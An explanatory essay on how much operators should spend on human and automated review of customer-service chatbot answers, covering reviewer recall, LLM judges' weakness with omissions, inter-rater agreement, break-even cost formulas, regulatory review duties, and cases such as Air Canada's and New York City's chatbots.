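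These failures don't show what share of fabrications lawyers catch, because nobody counted the ones they found and removed before filing. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) notes that studies of legal AI measure how often tools fail but not how likely a reviewer is to notice. Courts therefore require careful human review without knowing how well it works.

A fabricated citation appears on the page, so a person or a program can look it up. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5 search tools and tested it on excerpts with planted citation errors. It had a recall of 84.4% and an F1 of 55.0%, which implies that only about 41% of its flags were correct. A person would still have to review the flags, but each would identify a specific citation to check.

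Omissions are harder to catch than false statements. If Air Canada's chatbot had described the bereavement fare correctly but left out that customers must apply before travelling, every sentence would have been true. Williams argues that a text gives no sign of what it leaves out, so a reviewer can find a missing legal authority only by redoing the research.

LLM judges have particular trouble with omissions. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) made pairs of clinical notes that differed by a single error and tested whether a judge gave the faulty note the lower score. Eight kinds of judge did so 79% to 94% of the time when the error was an added or altered fact, but 50% to 63% of the time when a fact was missing. Guessing would give 50%. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026), AI systems together found 93 of 100 errors planted in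 psychology papers, and all seven they missed were omissions.

People may not share this weakness in catching omissions. Fox and colleagues cite a planted-error study, apparently the one with the 20 primary-care doctors, in which doctors caught omissions about as often as other errors, though they missed most errors of both kinds.

The judges improved when they first listed the facts from the consultation and then looked for each one in the note. The best version found 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the clean ones. A reviewer of chatbot answers could similarly check each answer against a list of the conditions it must mention for that type of fare. Breeden, in *Effective Generative AI Model Risk Management*, proposes something similar for financial companies, where a model compares each message with a list of statements that should be true of it and people review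 the questionable ones.

### What people notice that programs miss

Reviewers miss many wrong answers, but they may know things the model was never given. For example, an airline employee may have heard that morning that the company is waiving its change fee because of a storm. If the policy page doesn't mention the waiver yet, the employee can spot an outdated answer that an automatic check would pass.

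*AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (Patient Care Online, 2026) describes an analysis of more than 146,000 conversations between patients and primary-care staff. The AI drafts often lacked clinical context, so doctors had to edit them. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in real-world pilots needed to edit nearly all drafts before sending them.

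Review can remove many errors when they are easy to see. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, reports that checking notes made by speech-recognition software reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. A misheard word often makes a sentence nonsensical, but a language model's mistakes usually read well, so they may be harder to catch. The paper also cites a simulation in which clinicians averaged 4.5 minutes to edit a draft note, close to the four minutes assumed for reviewing a chatbot conversation.

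People can also notice faults that nobody thought to test for. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) examines silent failures in an AI system that had 4,286 automated tests and 827 other checks. Most of the failures occurred while every test was passing, and the most productive way to find them was to have a person use the product as a customer would. An LLM set up to criticise the previous day's output found real faults, including two in itself, but also reported one that did not exist.

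### How often reviewers agree

When reviewers disagree, at least one of them may be wrong, so operators often use agreement as a rough guide to reliability. But the percentage of answers on which reviewers agree is misleading when nearly all answers are good. For example, two reviewers might read the same 1,000 answers and each call 20 wrong, with only ten answers in common. They would agree on 980 answers, or 98%, but on only ten of the 30 that at least one of them rejected.

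Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two people who each rejected 2% of answers at random would agree on 96.08% of them (0.02² + 0.98²). With observed agreement of 98%, kappa is therefore (0.98 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608), or 0.49. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For ratings on a scale, weighted kappa penalises large differences more than small ones. With the usual quadratic weights, a two-point difference counts four times as much as a one-point difference.

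Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, used weighted kappa to measure agreement between raters of 200 conversations in which one person described a personal problem and another offered support. Three experts, three language models and a group of crowdworkers answered 21 questions about how empathic the replies were.

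Kim's two-stage sampling design depends on how well a judge predicts human ratings. Kim cites a range of 0.17 to 0.86 from this work, which is the agreement between the experts and one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a median of 0.60. The experts' agreement with each other ranged from 0.11 to 0.84, with a median of 0.58. Crowdworkers agreed with the experts much less, at a median of 0.33.

How much the experts agreed depended heavily on the wording of the question. They mostly agreed on whether a reply tried to explore the other person's feelings (median 0.76), because they could look for questions in the text. They agreed much less on whether it communicated an understanding of those feelings (0.29). One supporter wrote "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts found this dismissive, but one crowdworker thought it validated the person's emotions, another thought it encouraged them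 to say more, and a third thought it showed understanding.

The medians don't show that the model was a better judge than an expert, because Kumar and colleagues compared it with the middle of three expert ratings, which smooths out individual quirks. *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a similar study of emotional support, warns about this. Its two experts had kappas of 0.40 to 0.80 with each other, depending on the question, while two LLM judges had kappas of 0.63 to 0.72 with the experts' average.

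A judge can also score consistently and still agree poorly with others. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had nine people and two small models score 300 answers. The people's scores had an average correlation of 0.967 with one another, but the models' correlations with the human average were only 0.275 and 0.340. Yet each model scored every answer three times and gave the same score each time on more than 92% of them. The answers came from a tiny, outdated model, and many were probably so poor that people found them easy to score. Larger judges would probably do better.

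### When there is no single correct label

When two reviewers disagree about a refund deadline, one of them made a mistake and they can look up the answer, but there may be no fact to look up when they disagree about whether a reply was dismissive. Kumar and colleagues compared some of the ratings with those of the people who had asked for support. On six of nine questions, these people agreed more with the crowdworkers than with the experts, though still not closely. An operator has to decide whether to measure what experts approve of or what users find helpful.

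Clear written rules reduce disagreement. When Fox and colleagues asked two models to grade how serious various missing facts were, their agreement (kappa) was 0.177. With a written rubric it was 0.662, but the second test used a different pair of models and different facts, so the increase can't all be attributed to the rubric. Two clinicians each applied the rubric to separate findings. Their grades matched the existing grades 25 times out of 32 and were never more than one grade away.

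Mistakes in human labels also make an automatic judge look worse than it is. Suppose the assumed operator tests a perfect judge, one that flags all 2,000 wrong answers and nothing else, against reviewers who catch 70% of wrong answers and reject 1% of good ones. The reviewers label 1,400 wrong answers and 980 good ones as wrong. Measured against those 2,380 labels, the perfect judge seems to have a recall of 59% and a precision of 70%, so the operator could spend months trying to fix it unnecessarily.

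Experts' written answers need checking too. Fox and colleagues compared 98 notes by clinicians with transcripts of the consultations, and every note differed from its transcript in at least one important way. Many of the differences were omissions, some of which may have been sensible. When the judge and the reviewer disagree about a chatbot answer, a second review would show which of them was mistaken. If the rule itself is unclear, the operator should record the answer as disputed rather than settle it by majority vote.

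### Raising reviewers' recall

An operator can measure its reviewers' recall by adding conversations with planted errors to their queue and counting how many errors they catch. If recall is about 70%, the operator needs 81 planted errors to measure it to within ten percentage points and 323 to measure it to within five. At $2.74 per review, that costs about $220 or $890. The planted errors should resemble real ones, for instance by reusing wrong answers that customers have reported. Litvak cautions that nobody knows how the errors planted in the psychology papers compare with those in real papers, and the same uncertainty applies to errors planted in chatbot conversations.

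Planting errors doesn't necessarily make reviewers more careful. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases among the images did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image.

If one reader catches 70% of wrong answers, two readers who can each stop an answer would together catch 91% (1 − 0.3²), provided their misses were independent. But some errors may get past everyone, as with repeated automatic checks. If 20% of the wrong answers do, a reader who catches 70% overall must miss 12.5% of the rest, and two such readers together catch about 79% of all wrong answers.

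| Who reads the 1,600 flagged wrong answers | Recall | Stopped | Reach users, including 400 never flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reader | 70% | 1,120 | 880 |
| Two readers, some errors fool both | 79% | 1,260 | 740 |
| Two readers, independent misses | 91% | 1,456 | 544 |

A second reader doubles the cost of review and adds false alarms. The two readers should also work separately. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven ways Wolfe and colleagues tried to help people find rare targets. Having two people search together did not help, nor did making people respond more slowly.

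Shorter shifts cost little to try, but most of the evidence for them comes from vigilance tasks unlike reading. If mind wandering causes most misses, breaks may help more than working more slowly. To see whether shorter shifts might help, an operator can plant errors throughout the day and compare the share that reviewers catch in the first and last hours of a shift.

Hiding the judge's verdict should reduce automation bias, but it also removes the judge's help when the judge is right. The verdict is also hard to hide, because reviewers know that every conversation in a queue of flags has been flagged. The operator could mix in some unflagged conversations, though this makes errors rarer in the queue. The operator could also record the reviewer's own decision first, then show the verdict and let the reviewer change the decision. Reviewers must see the chatbot's answer, but they can read the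 question and look up the rule first.

To check an answer against its source, the reviewer needs the source passage on the screen. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify, which is a reason to make the comparison easy. Showing the judge's reasoning is less promising, since explanations don't reliably reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) describes a tool that points reviewers to unsupported claims and omissions. The reviewer still needs access to the full policy, because the software may have retrieved the wrong passage.

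Wolfe and colleagues tried seven methods of helping people find rare targets more often, and only one worked. It gave people short bursts of searching in which targets were common and told them whether they had been right. A chatbot operator could start each shift with ten practice conversations, half of them containing errors, and show reviewers the correct verdict after each. These would be about a ninth of the 90 conversations a reviewer reads in a day.

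The bursts of practice also increased false alarms. If practice raised reviewers' recall from 70% to 80% but made them reject another 5% of the good answers in the queue, they would stop 160 more wrong answers a day but withhold 490 more good ones.

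## Setting the review budget against the cost of wrong answers

Practice that stops 160 more wrong answers a day but withholds 490 more good ones is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least three times as much damage as a withheld good one. An operator faces the same kind of comparison whenever it sets a review budget. It can make the comparison consistently by adding up four costs:

total cost = automatic checks + human review + good answers delayed or withheld + (wrong answers that reach users × average loss from each)

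The best policy is the one with the lowest total, which may not be the one that lets the fewest wrong answers through.

### Five policies for the assumed chatbot

The table compares five policies for the assumed chatbot's 100,000 conversations a day. As before, the judge costs $800 a day, catches 80% of wrong answers and flags 10% of good ones. A human review costs $2.74, and reviewers recognise 70% of the wrong answers they read.

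| Policy | Spending a day | Wrong answers that reach users | Good answers affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitoring | $0 | 2,000 | None |
| Random review of 5% after release | $13,700 | 2,000 (reviewers later find about 70) | None |
| Judge, then human review of flags before release | $32,000 | 880 | 9,800 delayed |
| Human review of everything before release | $274,000 | 600 | 98,000 delayed |
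| Judge, with all flagged answers withheld | $800 | 400 | 9,800 lost |

Leaving delays aside for now, reviewing the flags costs $32,000 more than doing nothing and stops 1,120 wrong answers. It pays if the average loss from a wrong answer is more than

$32,000 / 1,120 ≈ $29

Reviewing everything costs another $242,000 and stops only 280 more wrong answers, so the extra spending pays only above

$242,000 / 280 ≈ $860

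The second figure is about 30 times the first because the extra reading consists of 88,600 answers that the judge passed, of which only 400 are wrong. The same reasoning works for a single conversation. A review is worthwhile if

chance that the answer is wrong × reviewers' recall × average loss > cost of the review

If a wrong answer causes an average loss of $100, people should read any answer that has more than about a 4% chance of being wrong. Flagged answers have a 14% chance, well above that threshold, and unflagged ones have a 0.45% chance, well below it.

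Withholding all flagged answers looks like a bargain in the table, but the $800 doesn't include the cost to the 9,800 customers who should have received a good answer. Comparing its total with that of reviewing the flags shows that withholding is cheaper when

cost of a withheld good answer < $3.19 + 4.9% of the average loss

If the average loss is $100, the limit is about $8.

Many customers who get no answer will ask an employee instead. If live agents handle all 11,400 flagged conversations at eight minutes each, the operator spends about $63,200 a day, including the cost of the judge. This stops 480 more wrong answers than reviewing the flags, at about $65 each. If the agents were wrong 1% of the time, about 510 wrong answers would reach customers. That is still fewer than the 600 that get through when people review every conversation, at less than a quarter of the cost. Even an operator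 whose average loss is above $860 would therefore do better to hire agents for the flagged conversations than reviewers for every conversation. The agents should look up the answer before seeing the chatbot's draft, because otherwise they may repeat its mistake.

The random sample seems to be the worst buy when judged only by the individual answers it corrects, since each correction would cost $196 even if all of them arrived in time. Finding one error can also prevent many others. Suppose an outdated document makes the chatbot give 50 customers a day the same wrong rule. Reviewers who read 5% of conversations have an 83% chance of catching at least one of those answers on the first day. If each wrong answer costs $20, correcting the document saves $1,000 a day from then on. The sample also gives the operator its error rate, which it needs to calculate all of these break-even points.

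### How the break-even point moves

The next table shows how large the average loss must be before it pays to review the judge's flags. Only the chatbot's error rate and the judge's false positive rate change.

| Share of answers that are wrong | False positive rate 10% | 5% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $507 | $263 | $67 |
| 0.5% | $104 | $55 | $17 |
| 2% | $29 | $17 | $7 |
| 5% | $13 | $9 | $5 |

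When the chatbot improves, the same review team becomes harder to justify. If the error rate falls from 2% to 0.5%, the reviewers read slightly more false alarms (9,950 a day instead of 9,800) but stop only a quarter as many wrong answers. A judge with a false positive rate of 1% would more than make up for this. The table overstates the benefit of such a judge, though, because a stricter threshold usually lowers recall.

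The break-even point for reviewing everything rises even further. With the original judge, it is about $340 at an error rate of 5% and about $3,500 at 0.5%.

The share of wrong answers that reviewers catch matters just as much. If they catch only 35%, as doctors did when checking AI-drafted messages, reviewing the flags is worth the money only if a wrong answer costs more than $57. The break-even point is the same if reviewers catch 70% but work after release, and only half of their corrections arrive in time to help. Writing a correct answer and fixing the source adds $6.84 for each error found, which raises the original break-even point from $29 to about $35.

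### Delays, shared mistakes and rare disasters

The break-even points do not include the cost of delays. If each good answer that arrives late costs the operator $1 in lost sales or goodwill, reviewing the flagged answers pays only when a wrong answer costs more than $37, instead of $29. Reviewing every answer pays only when a wrong answer costs more than about $1,180, instead of $860.

These figures also depend on reviewers being equally good at catching errors that the judge flagged and errors that it missed. Errors that the judge misses may well be harder for people to spot too. If reviewers caught 80% of the flagged wrong answers but only 30% of the unflagged ones, their overall recall would still be 70%. Reviewing the flagged answers would be worthwhile if each wrong answer cost more than $25, a slightly lower threshold than before. Reviewing the rest would stop only another 120 wrong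 answers, and the break-even point for doing so would rise to about $2,000 per wrong answer.

Rare disasters are the hardest to include in the average loss. Suppose one wrong answer in 100,000 leads to a loss of $1 million. This adds $10 to the average loss per wrong answer, but the assumed chatbot would cause such a loss only about once every 50 days. A month's records would have a 55% chance of containing none, in which case an operator relying on them would set its review budget too low. A small company might also go bankrupt after a single such loss, so it has reason to spend more than the average suggests, or to stop its chatbot from answering the questions that could cause one.

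### What wrong answers have cost

The $29 break-even point is of little use unless an operator can roughly estimate its own average loss. Few cases come with a precise figure. The Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay Moffatt C$812.02 (about US$600 at the time), including damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees. The airline also spent staff time on months of emails and on defending the claim. Before the case, it had offered him a C$200 coupon, which he did not accept.

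If a wrong answer cost US$600 when it led to a claim and nothing otherwise, about one in 20 wrong answers would have to lead to a claim for reviewing the flags to pay for itself. The real proportion is probably much lower, since most people won't go to a tribunal over a fare.

But payments to customers are a poor measure of the damage. Until the tribunal ruled, Moffatt bore the loss and Air Canada kept the extra fare. An operator that counts only its own payments would treat a mistake that overcharges its customers as free, or even profitable, as long as they don't complain. The average loss in the formula should therefore include what customers lose. (A refund then moves part of the loss from the customer to the operator, so it mustn't be counted twice.)

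Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot, and the tribunal called this "a remarkable submission". The tribunal also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the airline's website against another. A link to the right page may therefore fail to protect an operator from a claim, although the decision doesn't mention any warning on the chatbot itself.

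When Cursor, an AI programming tool, began logging customers out unexpectedly in April 2025, its support bot attributed the logouts to a login policy that did not exist. Michael Truell, one of the company's founders, corrected this on Reddit, writing "We have no such policy," according to eWeek. Customers were free to use Cursor on several machines, and a security update had caused the logouts. Some users threatened to cancel, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1039* mentions reported cancellations but doesn't give a number.

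A subscription business can lose money this way even if no one makes a claim. If a subscriber brings in $240 a year and one in ten of those who receive an invented rule cancels, the average first-year loss is $24 per affected subscriber, close to the break-even point. Customers also discussed the bot's mistake on public forums, which spread it well beyond the bot's own conversations.

Amiram Shachar, who runs the security company Upwind, told Fortune that after complaints about its chatbot's false answers, the payments company Klarna had reversed a plan to replace all its human customer service agents. If he is right about the reason, the chatbot's errors cost Klarna some of the savings it had expected from automation.

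### New York City's business chatbot

New York City launched a chatbot for business owners in September 2023, and in 2024 reporters found that it recommended breaking the law. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), it told employers they could take a cut of their workers' tips and suggested that landlords could discriminate against tenants with housing vouchers. It also said shops could refuse cash, which a city law had prohibited since 2020.

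A business that followed this advice could face penalties, but its workers, tenants or customers would also be hurt, and they might never know that a chatbot was involved. Nobody seems to have added up these losses. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) reports that Kevin Kim, the commissioner whose department offered the tool, had brought up the Air Canada case and said that government could not lose people's trust "even one time".

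The city added stronger warnings, quoted in THE CITY's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024), that users should always double-check the information and not treat answers as legal or professional advice. The city also improved some answers and apparently restricted the questions the bot would accept. Building the bot's foundations had reportedly cost nearly $600,000. In January 2026, the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable" and cited it as a possible budget saving. By 4 February, the city had taken it down.

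The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) describes weekly monitoring reports in which the technology office measured the city chatbot's accuracy at over 95%. The office had divided by the number of prompts for which it had recorded answers. When the auditors divided by the number of questions people had asked, accuracy in August 2025 ranged from 84.8% to 92.7%. The office's figure also left out answers it had classified as having "room for improvement".

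The two sides also disagreed about user feedback. People asked more than 2,200 questions in July and August 2025 and rated 70 answers, 50 of them negatively. The negative ratings were 71% of all ratings but about 2.3% of the number of questions. The office preferred a percentage based on all responses, which treats everyone who didn't give a rating as satisfied. Neither figure comes from a random sample, so neither reliably measures how often the chatbot was wrong.

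An accurate estimate of the error rate matters for the review budget because the number of wrong answers depends directly on that rate. An operator that believes the rate is 2% when it is 10% will underestimate its losses from wrong answers by a factor of five.

### How much review the law requires

An operator must spend enough on review to meet its legal duties, even if the formula suggests spending less. Under two prominent sets of rules, that minimum is well below the cost of reviewing every conversation.

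Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets human oversight requirements only for systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. A shop's support chatbot normally isn't one, but a system that a public authority uses to decide who qualifies for benefits can be. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, companies must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it.

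The oversight measures in Article 14 must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The Article doesn't require anyone to read every output of a high-risk system. Its strictest rule applies to certain remote biometric identification systems, where at least two qualified people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it. That rule has exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. An operator could therefore satisfy Article 14 by reviewing outputs according to risk, if its staff had the skill and authority to intervene.

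In the United States, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, or FINRA, supervises brokerage firms. Its guidance from May 2024 puts a firm's chatbot messages into one of three categories, depending on their nature and how many people receive them. The two that matter for ordinary customers are:

- Correspondence, which goes to no more than 25 retail customers within 30 days. Firms need written review procedures, but they don't have to review every message before using it. They must train staff in the procedures and check that staff follow them.
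- Retail communications, which go to more than 25 retail customers within 30 days. A registered principal, a supervisor with a FINRA qualification, must normally approve these before use. Messages that neither make a recommendation nor promote a product are exempt, as are posts in interactive online forums.

An answer that the chatbot composes for one customer would usually count as correspondence. If the chatbot gives the same product recommendation to hundreds of people, a principal may have to approve the text first. A firm could probably approve each standard reply just once, so the cost of review wouldn't grow with traffic.

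FINRA's *3110. Supervision* requires a registered principal to carry out reviews of correspondence and record them in writing. FINRA's guidance on supervising electronic communications, *Regulatory Notice 07-59*, doesn't require firms to review all of them. According to Plyler's summary of FINRA's more recent advice, *FINRA Highlights Trends and Risks in Member Firms’ Use of GenAI* (2025), firms should also regularly test their AI tools and monitor both prompts and outputs.

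In *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026), FINRA proposes relaxing the rule for retail communications too. Each firm would decide which ones need approval before use, based on factors such as the product's complexity and whether the message makes a recommendation. One reason for the proposal is the speed and volume of AI-generated messages. The firm would remain responsible for every message, whether a person or a program wrote it. FINRA took comments on the proposal until 11 September 2026.

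The notice also gives some evidence of how well approval works. From 2023 to 2025, FINRA's staff reviewed 172,898 retail communications that firms had filed after first use and found 10% of them noncompliant. A principal at the firm has to approve a communication before filing it, so a qualified person had already approved the noncompliant ones. Among new firms' first-year filings, 69% were noncompliant. Some faults may have been technical, but the higher rate at new firms supports concentrating reviews where the risk is highest.

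The law can require more review than the formula recommends. Suppose a brokerage with the assumed traffic decides that its procedures call for 500 reviews a day by principals who cost twice as much as the assumed reviewers. It would spend about $2,740 a day on review even if its wrong answers did almost no damage.

An operator that meets specific rules like these can still be liable. The tribunal held Air Canada liable for failing to take reasonable care. It cited no rule about monitoring chatbots and didn't say how much monitoring would have been enough. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand suggested a general test, under which a precaution is reasonable if it costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. This is essentially the rule given earlier for a single review. Canadian tribunals don't have to apply it, but an operator that has compared the cost of its checks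 with the likely losses can at least explain why it chose them.

### Shop support

For most shops, a typical wrong answer probably costs less than $29, so reviewing every flag would lose money. But that is an average, and subjects differ widely. In the earlier sampling example, the assumed chatbot had 20,000 conversations about refunds and fares, and 6% of those answers were wrong, compared with 1% of the rest.

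| Subject | Flags | Cost of judge and review | Wrong answers stopped | Cost for each one stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds and fares | 2,840 | $7,900 | 672 | $12 |
| Everything else | 8,560 | $24,100 | 448 | $54 |

If a wrong answer costs $20 on average in both groups, the total cost is $40,000 a day with no monitoring and $49,600 with every flag reviewed. Reviewing only the flags on refunds and fares lowers it to $34,500. The shop could then add 500 random reviews a day for $1,370, and the total would still be lower than with no monitoring. Refund errors probably also cost more than errors in product descriptions, which strengthens the case for dividing the reviews this way.

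A shop could save more by preventing errors than by reviewing answers to find them. If a program inserts the refund deadline from a table, the shop doesn't have to pay people to catch the chatbot's mistakes about it.

### A government information service

New York's chatbot answered about 36 questions a day in July and August 2025. At $2.74 per answer, having a person read every answer before release would have cost the city about $100 a day. A reviewer who knew the relevant law would have cost more. At $15.17 per answer, the assumed price of a ten-minute review by a nurse, the total would have been about $540 a day, or just under $200,000 a year.

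Full review also stops more errors per dollar when the error rate is high. If 10% of answers are wrong and reviewers catch 70% of those, the cheaper review costs about $39 for each wrong answer stopped and the more expensive review about $217. At an error rate of 2%, even the cheaper review costs $196. These costs seem reasonable for advice about tips or housing, given the possible harm to workers and tenants.

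Users would have to wait for a city employee to approve each answer, and the wait could last overnight unless the city paid for a night shift. But a business owner with a question about housing vouchers can usually wait until morning, and the service could email the approved answer.

A busier service couldn't afford to have people review every answer. It could write approved replies to common questions, such as what the minimum wage is, which New York's bot failed to answer correctly. People could then review the answers on subjects where a mistake could lead someone to break the law.

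A government service can also harm people by being too cautious. The technology office examined 48 questions that its chatbot should have answered and found that it had failed to answer 23, including some about childcare. A parent who gets no answer may miss out on help they are entitled to, and the formula should include that loss as well as any fine for following wrong advice.

### Medical advice

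One wrong medical answer can kill someone, but the case for having a professional read every answer is less clear when dangerous answers are rare. Suppose the assumed chatbot gave medical advice and one answer in 10,000 was dangerous, or ten a day. Having nurses spend ten minutes on every conversation would cost about $1.5 million a day. If they caught 70% of the dangerous answers, that would be about $217,000 for each one stopped. If they caught 35%, as the doctors in the simulation did, it would be about $433,000.

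US government agencies commonly value preventing a death at more than $10 million when they assess safety rules. At $10 million, the more expensive review would pay for itself if at least one in 23 dangerous answers would otherwise lead to a death. Nobody knows the proportion. Many people will ignore the advice or check it with a pharmacist, but some will act on it at once.

An operator can usually separate the most dangerous subjects from the rest, so it doesn't have to settle that question. Suppose 500 of the day's questions are about drug doses, and half of the ten dangerous answers come from them. Nurses could answer those questions themselves, without a draft from the chatbot, for about $7,600 a day. If they made no dangerous mistakes, this would cost about $1,500 for each dangerous answer avoided, less than a hundredth of the price of reviewing everything.

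The other five dangerous answers are spread across 99,500 conversations. When a message mentions symptoms such as chest pain, the chatbot could refuse to answer and tell the user to seek urgent care. Someone with harmless heartburn may then go to hospital unnecessarily, so the operator has to account for false alarms here too. Dangerous answers that no rule anticipates will still reach users. If the operator can't make them rare enough by narrowing what the chatbot may discuss, it shouldn't offer medical advice through a chatbot, since no affordable number of reviewers would catch them.
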